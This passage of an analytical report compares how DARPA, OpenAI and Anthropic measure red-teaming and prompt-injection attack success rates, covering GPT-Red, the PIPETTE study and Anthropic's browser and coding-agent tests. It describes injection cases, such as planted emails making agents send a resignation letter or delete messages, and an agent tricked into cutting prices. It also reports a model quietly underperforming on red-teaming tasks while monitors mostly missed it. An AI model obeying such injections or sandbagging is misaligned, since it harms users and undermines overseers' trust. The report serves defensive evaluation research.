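With equal weights, an attack that does nothing can even beat the baseline. One that leaves the vehicle at full speed (P = 1) but is very quick and cheap (T = C = 0.1) scores 2.5. DARPA can limit this problem by giving damage more weight. With θP at 0.8, for example, a harmless attack cannot score above 1.25. DARPA says it designed the metric to show a range of trade-offs instead of a single best attack, and Bastian's slides plot damage, time and cost on separate axes. Publishing those three values would be more informative than ARTE alone.

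The slides define P for drones in a way that could reverse the score. They use the mission success rate without an attack and the mission *failure* rate under attack. Taken literally, this definition would make P rise as more missions failed, and the red team's score would fall. The call for proposals avoids this by comparing the same measure of performance with and without an attack.

### A measure of attack capacity

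DARPA told bidders that SABER is "not interested in defense" and that making the tested systems more robust is out of scope. The red team will share its findings with the systems' owners, but SABER sets no target for repairs. Some public descriptions nevertheless make SABER sound like a defensive project. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) does so in its title, and Kitware says its work will evaluate the "resilience" of battlefield systems.

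ARTE fits this purpose because it measures how well the red team attacks. P contains some information about resilience. A vehicle that still reaches its goal at 80% of its usual speed has kept its essential function, which is close to what NIST means by withstanding an attack. But ARTE combines that information with the attackers' time and costs, and it has no term for how quickly the vehicle's supervisor notices a problem or how long the vehicle takes to recover.

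A rising score is also limited evidence for the new tools. DARPA hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools will assess systems more effectively than one without them. But by the ninth month the team will also have had three earlier chances to study the same kind of vehicle. The published plan doesn't include a second team that keeps using the old tools, so it will be hard to separate the effect of the toolkit from that of practice. The terrain will also become more difficult with each experiment. Comparing attacked and unattacked runs on the same terrain corrects for part of this, but an attack may work better on difficult ground.

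Repairs would complicate the score further. If the vehicle's owners used the red team's feedback to fix a weakness after the third month, the next attack might take longer and do less damage. ARTE would then fall, so an improvement in the vehicle would look like a failure of the programme. However, Sinha and colleagues warn that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. The owners may instead have to add a separate safeguard or restrict where the vehicle operates.

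Bastian's slides call the reciprocal of the score, 1/ARTE, a proxy for operational security risk, but it falls as attacks become cheaper, faster or more damaging. In the worked example, it drops from 0.63 to 0.45 while the danger to the vehicle grows. It makes more sense as a rough measure of how hard the vehicle is to attack, similar to the hours of expert effort that the UK AI Security Institute uses to assess chatbots' safeguards.

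SABER's toolkit could support such a measurement later. DARPA expects organisations including US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's office for operational testing to take over SABER's results. One of them could attack the same vehicle before and after a repair, with equally skilled adaptive attackers and the same access, terrain, weights and scaling. If ARTE then fell because the attacks did less damage or took more effort, that would be evidence that the vehicle had become harder to attack.

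## OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI has built a model that writes attacks, tries them on other models and improves with practice, whereas DARPA wants SABER's toolkit to recommend attacks to a small human team. OpenAI then trains its products to resist the attacks that worked. Unlike Microsoft, it also publishes failure rates for some successive models.

The approach rests on the assumption that the product will become harder to break if the attacker finds more flaws. A November 2026 study gives some reason to doubt this.

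### Invited experts

OpenAI's first red teams were made up of people, including outside experts invited to test the image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Before each campaign, staff write a threat model and use it to choose testers, who may know a science, a language or the politics of a region. Staff also choose which version of the model to give them. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, and testing a later one shows gaps in the safeguards. Afterwards, staff turn the better findings into automated tests that they can rerun on later models.

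OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns grew to include more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They worked in four phases from March to June 2024 and used the full iPhone app only in the last phase.

A hundred people can find an attack that works on a model, but they can't easily write the thousands of varied examples the model needs to learn to resist it. Programs can produce that many, but OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that automated attackers tended either to repeat attacks already known to work or to invent new ones that failed.

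### Find, retrain, redeploy

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Any page or email the agent opens may contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker the company trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

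The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses that record to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle several times before submitting a final version. Its reward depends on whether the attack works, so it also adapts over the course of training.

OpenAI chose this method partly because the harmful tasks it cares about take many steps. Earlier automated tools mostly got a model to produce a particular phrase or make one wrong tool call. OpenAI reports that its attacker could lead the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

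The attacker sees the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. This access helps OpenAI find flaws before criminals do, but the attacker's success rate applies only to someone with the same access.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent on the cases it currently fails. Staff also use the records to improve monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and other safeguards around the model. If criminals are already using an attack, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same process. After the attacker found a new class of injection, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025.

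This loop covers more of what NIST means by resilience than a success rate does, because it changes the system in response to attacks. OpenAI calls it a rapid response loop, but the announcement doesn't give the time from discovery to release or the attack success rates before and after the update. The company expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved" and aims to make attacks require more resources. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, which limits the damage when an attack gets through.

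### Self-play training

On 15 July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a stronger attacker (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, such as a successful injection. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and also finishes its task. Without the second condition, a defender could earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

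If GPT-Red finds a trick that works on most defenders, it earns a lot of reward at first and uses the trick more often. The defenders then see the trick constantly and learn to ignore it, so the reward falls and GPT-Red has to find another. An attacker that trains against an unchanging model has no such pressure to find new tricks, because its first good one keeps working.

Each training scenario has a threat model that defines what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as success. The defenders in these scenarios are practice opponents. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, a separate public model. Earlier versions of the attacker had generated attacks for training every production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house because it trained the model to attack.

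OpenAI says it used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. It doesn't give a figure in chips, hours or dollars, so outsiders can't work out how much computing power or money it took to find each flaw.

### GPT-Red against human testers

OpenAI used an internal copy of an indirect prompt-injection arena from Dziemian and colleagues to compare GPT-Red with human testers. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

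That is a big gap, but the announcement doesn't say how many tries or how much time each side had. The score counts scenarios in which an attack succeeded, so more tries can raise it. If every try has the same independent chance of working, an attacker needs about thirteen times as many tries to succeed in 84% of scenarios as in 13%, whatever that chance is. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so it would probably take more. A program can easily make thirteen times as many tries as a person, and some of GPT-Red's lead may come from that. This hardly matters to a company that wants flaws found before release, but it matters more to anyone who reads the result as a comparison of skill.

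OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working vending machine that an AI agent runs in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. In a third test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had simply instructed to attack. This suggests that GPT-Red's special training gave it attacking ability beyond that of a strong general model, although ten scenarios is a small sample.

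### Failure rates after GPT-Red

OpenAI's headline result is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark as its best production model of four months earlier. OpenAI doesn't give the two failure rates. Drops from 60% to 10% and from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold, but a model that fails 10% of the time would still be easy to break.

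In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions that should outrank the user's own, such as the developer's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* takes this definition from the August 2026 update of the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. Injections are usually indirect, meaning they arrive in material that an agent reads. The outsider who wanted the contract in the invented email operation could only have used an indirect injection.

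OpenAI has published absolute failure rates for direct and indirect attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of OpenAI's indirect tests, about 75 times as often. Terra and Luna, two cheaper models in the family, did slightly better on the indirect tests, with failure rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

OpenAI averages GPT-Red's attack success over all attempts in environments kept out of training. It doesn't say how many attempts GPT-Red was allowed, so readers can't tell how many targets it would eventually break. At a 3.77% success rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts on each target would break about 32% of them, or fewer if the successes are concentrated on easy targets.

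An average can also hide a weak spot. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI puts the success rate of that class at "below 10%" on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the true figure is anywhere near 10%, an attacker who knows about this class would succeed far more often than the overall 0.05% suggests.

The 0.05% figure is also limited because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it against GPT-Red. The test used new environments, but GPT-Red had finished its own training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. GPT-Red revises its attacks during the test, which makes the test harder than one with fixed attacks. The result still doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against an attacker that uses different strategies.

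Fixed tests had become less useful by then. OpenAI says its latest models score close to the maximum on the common ones. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports from the June system card that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on injections arriving through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 on those arriving through function calls, the requests a model makes to other software.

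OpenAI has since released several newer models. The rates for GPT-6 Astra come from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by ctsd, a German consultancy, and those for GPT-6 Sol come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) by Cross.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Direct attacks that worked | Indirect attacks that worked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 0.05% | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
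| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0.01% | 8.5% of scenarios | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | 0.01% | 2.87% | Cross |

The August figures are averages over attempts, while ctsd counts scenarios, each of which may allow several attempts, so the last column doesn't show that security worsened in September and recovered in October. The two reports also don't establish that OpenAI used the same attacks each time. If the tests for the two Sol models matched, the indirect rate fell by about a quarter. None of these figures covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

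OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer just by doing less. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the model did not start refusing legitimate requests by default, but the July announcement gives no over-refusal rates.

### More attacks and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that a more successful attacker produces a better-defended model. It compared two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to write injections. Each tool attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The researchers then retrained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's successful attacks.

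PISmith was a much better attacker than RL-Hammer by the usual measures. It produced 7,132 working attacks and broke 69% of the 560 combinations at least once, while RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and broke 33%. The published settings imply that PISmith made about 16,000 attempts and RL-Hammer about 32,000, so their success rates per attempt were roughly 45% and 13%.

The researchers tested the retrained models on 40 cases from a different benchmark, choosing only cases where simple attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. They used one static attack and two adaptive attacks that could make about 250 attempts per case, and scored each model on its result against the most successful of the three. The model trained on PISmith's larger set was hijacked in 19 of the 40 cases, and the model trained on RL-Hammer's smaller set in 11.

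With 40 cases, this gap of 20 percentage points is uncertain. Its standard error is

√(0.475 × 0.525/40 + 0.275 × 0.725/40) ≈ 0.106

so an approximate 95% interval runs from −1 to 41 points. This calculation treats the two results as independent, but both models faced the same 40 cases. If every case that beat the stronger model also beat the weaker one, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 32 points. It would widen if the models mostly failed on different cases. Neither version accounts for luck in training, since a second run on the same attacks might produce a better or worse model.

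The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of good behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 cases each retrained model lost. Its last column is for PIPETTE-Red, the researchers' own attacker.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
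| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks led to a worse result than RL-Hammer's in three of the four setups, but two of those gaps are only one or two cases, and four coin tosses would give at least three heads 31% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that PISmith's attacks make for worse training, and better evidence that a larger collection of attacks doesn't automatically help. In the first setup, 2,850 extra attacks brought no visible benefit, and the interval allows for a benefit of at most about one point.

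The imitation rows look best, but imitation training also made the agent complete fewer ordinary tasks, which gives an attacker less to hijack. Llama-8B completed 40% of them with no attack present before retraining, and only about 16% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks.

### Rewarding new techniques

He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept rewording a few techniques. Two injections can share few words but rely on the same idea, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. A model trained on thousands of versions of one idea may learn to resist only that idea.

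To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They then used a statistical method called dictionary learning to condense the descriptions into 32 recurring techniques. Another model rated how fully these techniques explained attacks from a separate collection, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1. If a tool kept finding new techniques, its score should have risen during training. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early rounds, even as the number of successful attacks grew.

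PIPETTE-Red therefore gets an extra reward for novelty:

novelty reward = success × (1 − explained share)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. The explained share is how much of the attack the known techniques account for. A reworded old trick and an original attack that fails both earn almost no extra reward. The researchers update the list of techniques every 25 training steps and keep the old entries, so the attacker can't gain by returning to a trick it has dropped.

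PIPETTE-Red's score on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, and its attacks produced the most robust model in all four setups. But these results don't isolate the effect of variety, because PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen3-4B) and practised on twelve combinations of task and goal at each step, compared with four for the other tools. The defender may have gained from more attacks or more varied tasks as well as from more techniques. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and sampling and don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. They also haven't checked the judging model's scores against human ratings.

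The full PIPETTE method adds a new way to train the defender, in which the agent learns to check whether outside material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training also gives credit word by word, favouring words the agent would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. With this training, Llama-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks, about the same as before.

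The method also worked on larger models. The stronger of the two adaptive attacks hijacked Qwen3.6-27B in 28 of the 40 cases before training and in 2 afterwards. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had already trained to rank its instructions by authority, the count fell from 37 to 4. With a rival defence called SecOPD, the attack still hijacked Qwen3.6-27B in 12 cases. Five static attacks, run on a broader set of cases, succeeded about 0.5% of the time against both SecOPD and PIPETTE, so a team that ran only those attacks would have missed the difference.

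The attackers in these tests used a small model with 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might break more cases. The researchers also ran only one round of attack and repair, so the training would not have fixed any weakness that the repair introduced.

### OpenAI's work on attack diversity

He et al. didn't test GPT-Red, and OpenAI had been working on the problem of repetitive attacks since at least 2024. In its research from that year, one model generates many different goals for the attacker, and the attacker earns a separate reward for achieving each one, so it can't earn them all by repeatedly pursuing the easiest goal. It also earns a diversity reward for attacks that differ from its past attempts.

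The value of a diversity reward depends on how it measures difference. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated injection attacks, describes OpenAI's measure as a numerical representation of an attack's style. This should reflect the attack's technique better than a count of shared words would. RL-Hammer also used diversity rewards, but its developers found that the attacker could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. The published descriptions don't show whether an attacker could satisfy OpenAI's measure the same way.

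Self-play gives a stronger reason to expect varied attacks. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a model that never changed, whereas GPT-Red's opponents kept learning, and OpenAI argues that this forced it to find more diverse attacks. An early version discovered a new class of direct attack through self-play. However, He et al. point out that a well-defended model may leave the attacker with too few successes to learn from, and the attacker could then stall while flaws remain.

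OpenAI's July announcement does not report how many distinct techniques GPT-Red used or how GPT-5.6 performed against a separately trained attacker. The second result would be more useful because it would come from the kind of test that He and colleagues ran on their models.

### Outside testers and embedded assessors

A low success rate can also mean that the attacker performed below its ability. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep human attackers for comparison, though it isn't evidence that GPT-Red, a different model, also underperforms.

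gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI still needs human testers for attacks that GPT-Red can't carry out, those that use images or unfold over several turns of conversation. Outside organisations also test models before release. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI set out four areas for these assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

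One of these tests provides a rare estimate of repair time. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received versions with different layers of protection switched off. Without the outer filters, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, eleven days before the public release. The updated model refused every request in the test, which suggests that OpenAI fixed the problem within about a week.

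Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the flaw. The extra access showed that one layer of safeguards had weakened while another still worked.

On 16 November OpenAI announced a deeper form of outside testing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations will examine its models and safeguards with access to some internal material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

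Apollo's six staff will supply 24 person-months of skilled labour if they all work full time. They are a much smaller group than the one that tested GPT-4o, but they get more time and can see training records that those testers probably never saw.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week project. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

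Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the pilots fall short of that pledge. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from many safety researchers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the AI policy research group GovAI, sets a standard of continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Pilots of six weeks and four months don't meet that standard, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

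The assignments announced so far cover the behaviour of OpenAI's models and the quality of its monitoring. None checks GPT-Red's success rates, which remain OpenAI's own measurements of a model it trained against an attacker it built.

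## Anthropic's attack rates across model generations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes more of the conditions behind its attack success rates than OpenAI does. For many tests it gives the number of tries, the results with and without safeguards, and the share of scenarios the attacker eventually broke. But it changes its tests often, sometimes between models released weeks apart.

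Anthropic's first published attack success rate for a browser agent without added safeguards was 23.6%, in August 2025, compared with 2.64% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. With safeguards, the rate fell from 11.2% to zero. These figures come from different tests, so they can't show how much safer the agent became. Cases where Anthropic ran an older and a newer model through the same test provide better evidence.

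### Browser agents since the Chrome pilot

The series begins with the pilot of a Chrome extension that lets Claude read pages, click and type. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic tested 123 attacks in 29 scenarios, and that added safeguards cut the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user had to delete messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic ran all the tests in autonomous mode, where Claude asks for confirmation less often.

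Those two rates are comparable because only the safeguards changed. The number of tries is less clear. Thirteen successes in 123 would be 10.6% and fourteen would be 11.4%, so the 11.2% rate with safeguards probably averages several runs. *Anthropic Pilots Claude for Chrome with Safety Controls* reports that the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero on a narrower set of browser-specific attacks.

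Anthropic then switched to an adaptive attacker called Best-of-N, which tries and combines many techniques known to work. With improved safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of about 1%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful remaining risk. The drop from 11.2% to 1% reflects changes in the model, the safeguards and the attacker. Anthropic also tested its old and improved safeguards against the same attacker, which is a better way to judge the safeguards.

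By May 2026 Anthropic was using a test with 129 browser environments. VentureBeat reported the results from the Opus 4.8 system card. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. Safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. Anthropic's help page for its Chrome extension gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with current safeguards, but against a different set of attacks. That rate is at least six times lower, because of either the different test or a later change to the safeguards.

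Two months later, Opus 5 scored zero across 129 scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported. Anthropic also reran the evaluation it had developed for the Chrome pilot. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even with the extra safeguards off. A test can't show further improvement once every attack fails. In September, Anthropic reported results from a harder test in its system card for Fable 5.1.

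| Date and model | Test | Tries per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With them | Comparable with the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Chrome pilot | 123 attacks, 29 scenarios | Unclear | 23.6% | 11.2% | – |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Adaptive Best-of-N attacker | Several | – | About 1% | No, new attacker |
| May 2026, Opus 4.8 | 129 environments | Several | 31.5% | 0.5% | No, new test |
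| July 2026, Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | Several | 0% in at least one setting | See left | Probably |
| 2026, Opus 5 | Evaluation first built for the pilot | Unclear | 0% | – | No, but roughly with August 2025 |
| September 2026, Opus 5 | 110 new environments | 10 | 2.09% (7 of 110 broken) | 0% | No, new test |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | 110 new environments | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110 broken) | 0% | Yes |

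If July's 0% attack rate is for the product with its safeguards on, the comparable figure is Opus 4.8's 0.5%. If it is for the model alone, the comparable figure is 31.5%, and the improvement is much larger.

The September test also included Fable 5, the direct predecessor of Fable 5.1. Without safeguards, attackers broke 18 of 110 environments for Fable 5, compared with 10 for Fable 5.1. The gap is about 7 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 4.5 if the two results are treated as independent, so chance could explain it.

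With safeguards on, all 1,100 attack attempts against Fable 5.1 failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.27%, at 95% confidence. But the ten attempts in each environment were probably similar, and counting each of the 110 environments only once raises that limit to 2.7%. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, before using them on newer ones, whereas a criminal could develop attacks against Fable 5.1 itself.

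### One try and many tries on Gray Swan's benchmarks

The security firm Gray Swan supplies a second series, which doesn't depend on attacks that Anthropic wrote. For its current benchmark, it collected attacks from public competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and kept those that worked on several models.

An older Gray Swan benchmark shows most clearly how extra tries raise the attack success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% at one try, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If tries were independent and every target had the same chance of being broken, the rate would reach 38% at ten tries and exceed 99% at a hundred. The gap at a hundred tries suggests that some targets were very hard to break.

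Claude models eventually nearly reached the best possible score on that benchmark, and Gray Swan replaced it. TechFeed reports that the version used for Opus 5 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, the version in the Fable 5.1 card had 37 scenarios and 1,804.

| Benchmark version | Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older benchmark, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
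| New benchmark, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | – |
| New benchmark, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Enlarged benchmark, September 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Enlarged benchmark, September 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – |
| Enlarged benchmark, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

Attack rates are comparable within each version of the test but not between versions. Opus 5 was tested on two versions, and its 15-try rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The new attacks probably account for most of that rise, although Anthropic also changed the setup so that some requests went to an older model. Fable 5.1's September rate was half of Opus 5's July rate, but almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's September rate. Comparing across versions would therefore understate the progress in this case.

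Fable 5.1's low score is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so its true one-try rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. Even the top of that range is well below Opus 5's 0.4%. Most of the successes came when the model operated a computer through its screen, where the 15-try rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 tries, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard blocking filters on but without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Anthropic understands that the other companies' models ran as publicly available, with or without extra safeguards, so the comparison isn't exact.

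Anthropic now leaves out of its comparisons any models that participants attacked directly in the recent competitions. Those models tend to do worse because many of the attacks are tailored to them. This makes the remaining models easier to compare, but their attack rates then reflect attacks that people developed against other models.

### A stronger attacker for coding agents

Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and advice from human experts. In February 2026, Shade failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat. Seven months later, Anthropic reported results for two versions of Shade. Gray Swan had trained the newer one for longer, on more varied attacks.

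Each version was tested with 200 attack attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. All four models had "thinking" on, meaning they reasoned before they acted. The probes in the last column are detectors that inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them.

| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Newer Shade, no probes | Newer Shade, with probes |
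|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

Opus 5's attack rate rose from 2.68% against the older version of Shade to over 90% against the newer one because the attacker improved. Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older version but much less robust against the newer one. A company that had tested with only the older version might have overestimated Opus 5's robustness.

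The probes cut Fable 5.1's attack success rate on a single try from 56.87% to 12.80%. They helped far less over 200 tries, with the attacker still breaking 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair reason not to read 56.87% as the risk to an ordinary programmer. But attackers can spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can hijack any agent that summarises it. Each victim sees only one attempt, so detection depends on someone comparing reports across accounts.

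Shade has also attacked agents that control a computer through its screen. VentureBeat gives its February success rates against Opus 4.6 as 17.8% on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. The two 200-try rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and the September test also had 14 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 2 of 2,800 tries worked, in two different scenarios, with or without probes. A fall from 11 broken scenarios to 2 is large for such a small test, but Gray Swan may have retrained the attacker in between. In the September run, attacks worked in one scenario against Opus 5 and six against Fable 5. Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5 is better supported than its gain over Opus 4.6 because it comes from a single run.

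Gray Swan also found that some of its earlier runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. The September card corrects this error, but the "without thinking" rates for those models in earlier cards aren't a reliable baseline.

### When an older model takes over

Fable 5.1's coding rate partly reflects responses from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a filter detects a request on certain risky topics, such as cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. When Fable 5 launched in June, the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In September's coding test against the older Shade, however, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses counted as Fable 5.1's.

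The older Shade's attacks worked on 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The newer Shade's attacks worked on 56.87% of all requests. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of those requests and accounted for every successful attack, which implies that roughly 89% of the attacks that reached it worked (56.87% ÷ 64%). None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

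Fable 5.1 may therefore be much harder to hijack than its published coding rate suggests. But the filter didn't assign requests at random. An injection that asks a coding agent to steal data can look like hacking, so the filter may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 with the weaker ones. Testing with the filter off would separate the two explanations, but outside testers can't easily do this because Anthropic now requires them to keep its blocking filters on for security reasons.

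The browser test showed the same pattern. Opus 4.8 handled about 11% of the attack attempts in the test of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, or roughly 121, and 20 of those succeeded (about 17%). Fable 5.1 handled about 924, of which 8 succeeded (about 0.9%).

A filter that stops users from misusing a model can therefore make it easier for an outsider to hijack a user's agent. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, attacks succeeded about equally often with either model. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

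### Pasted text in Opus 5.5

Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model's resistance improved for web pages and tools but got worse for text that staff paste in.

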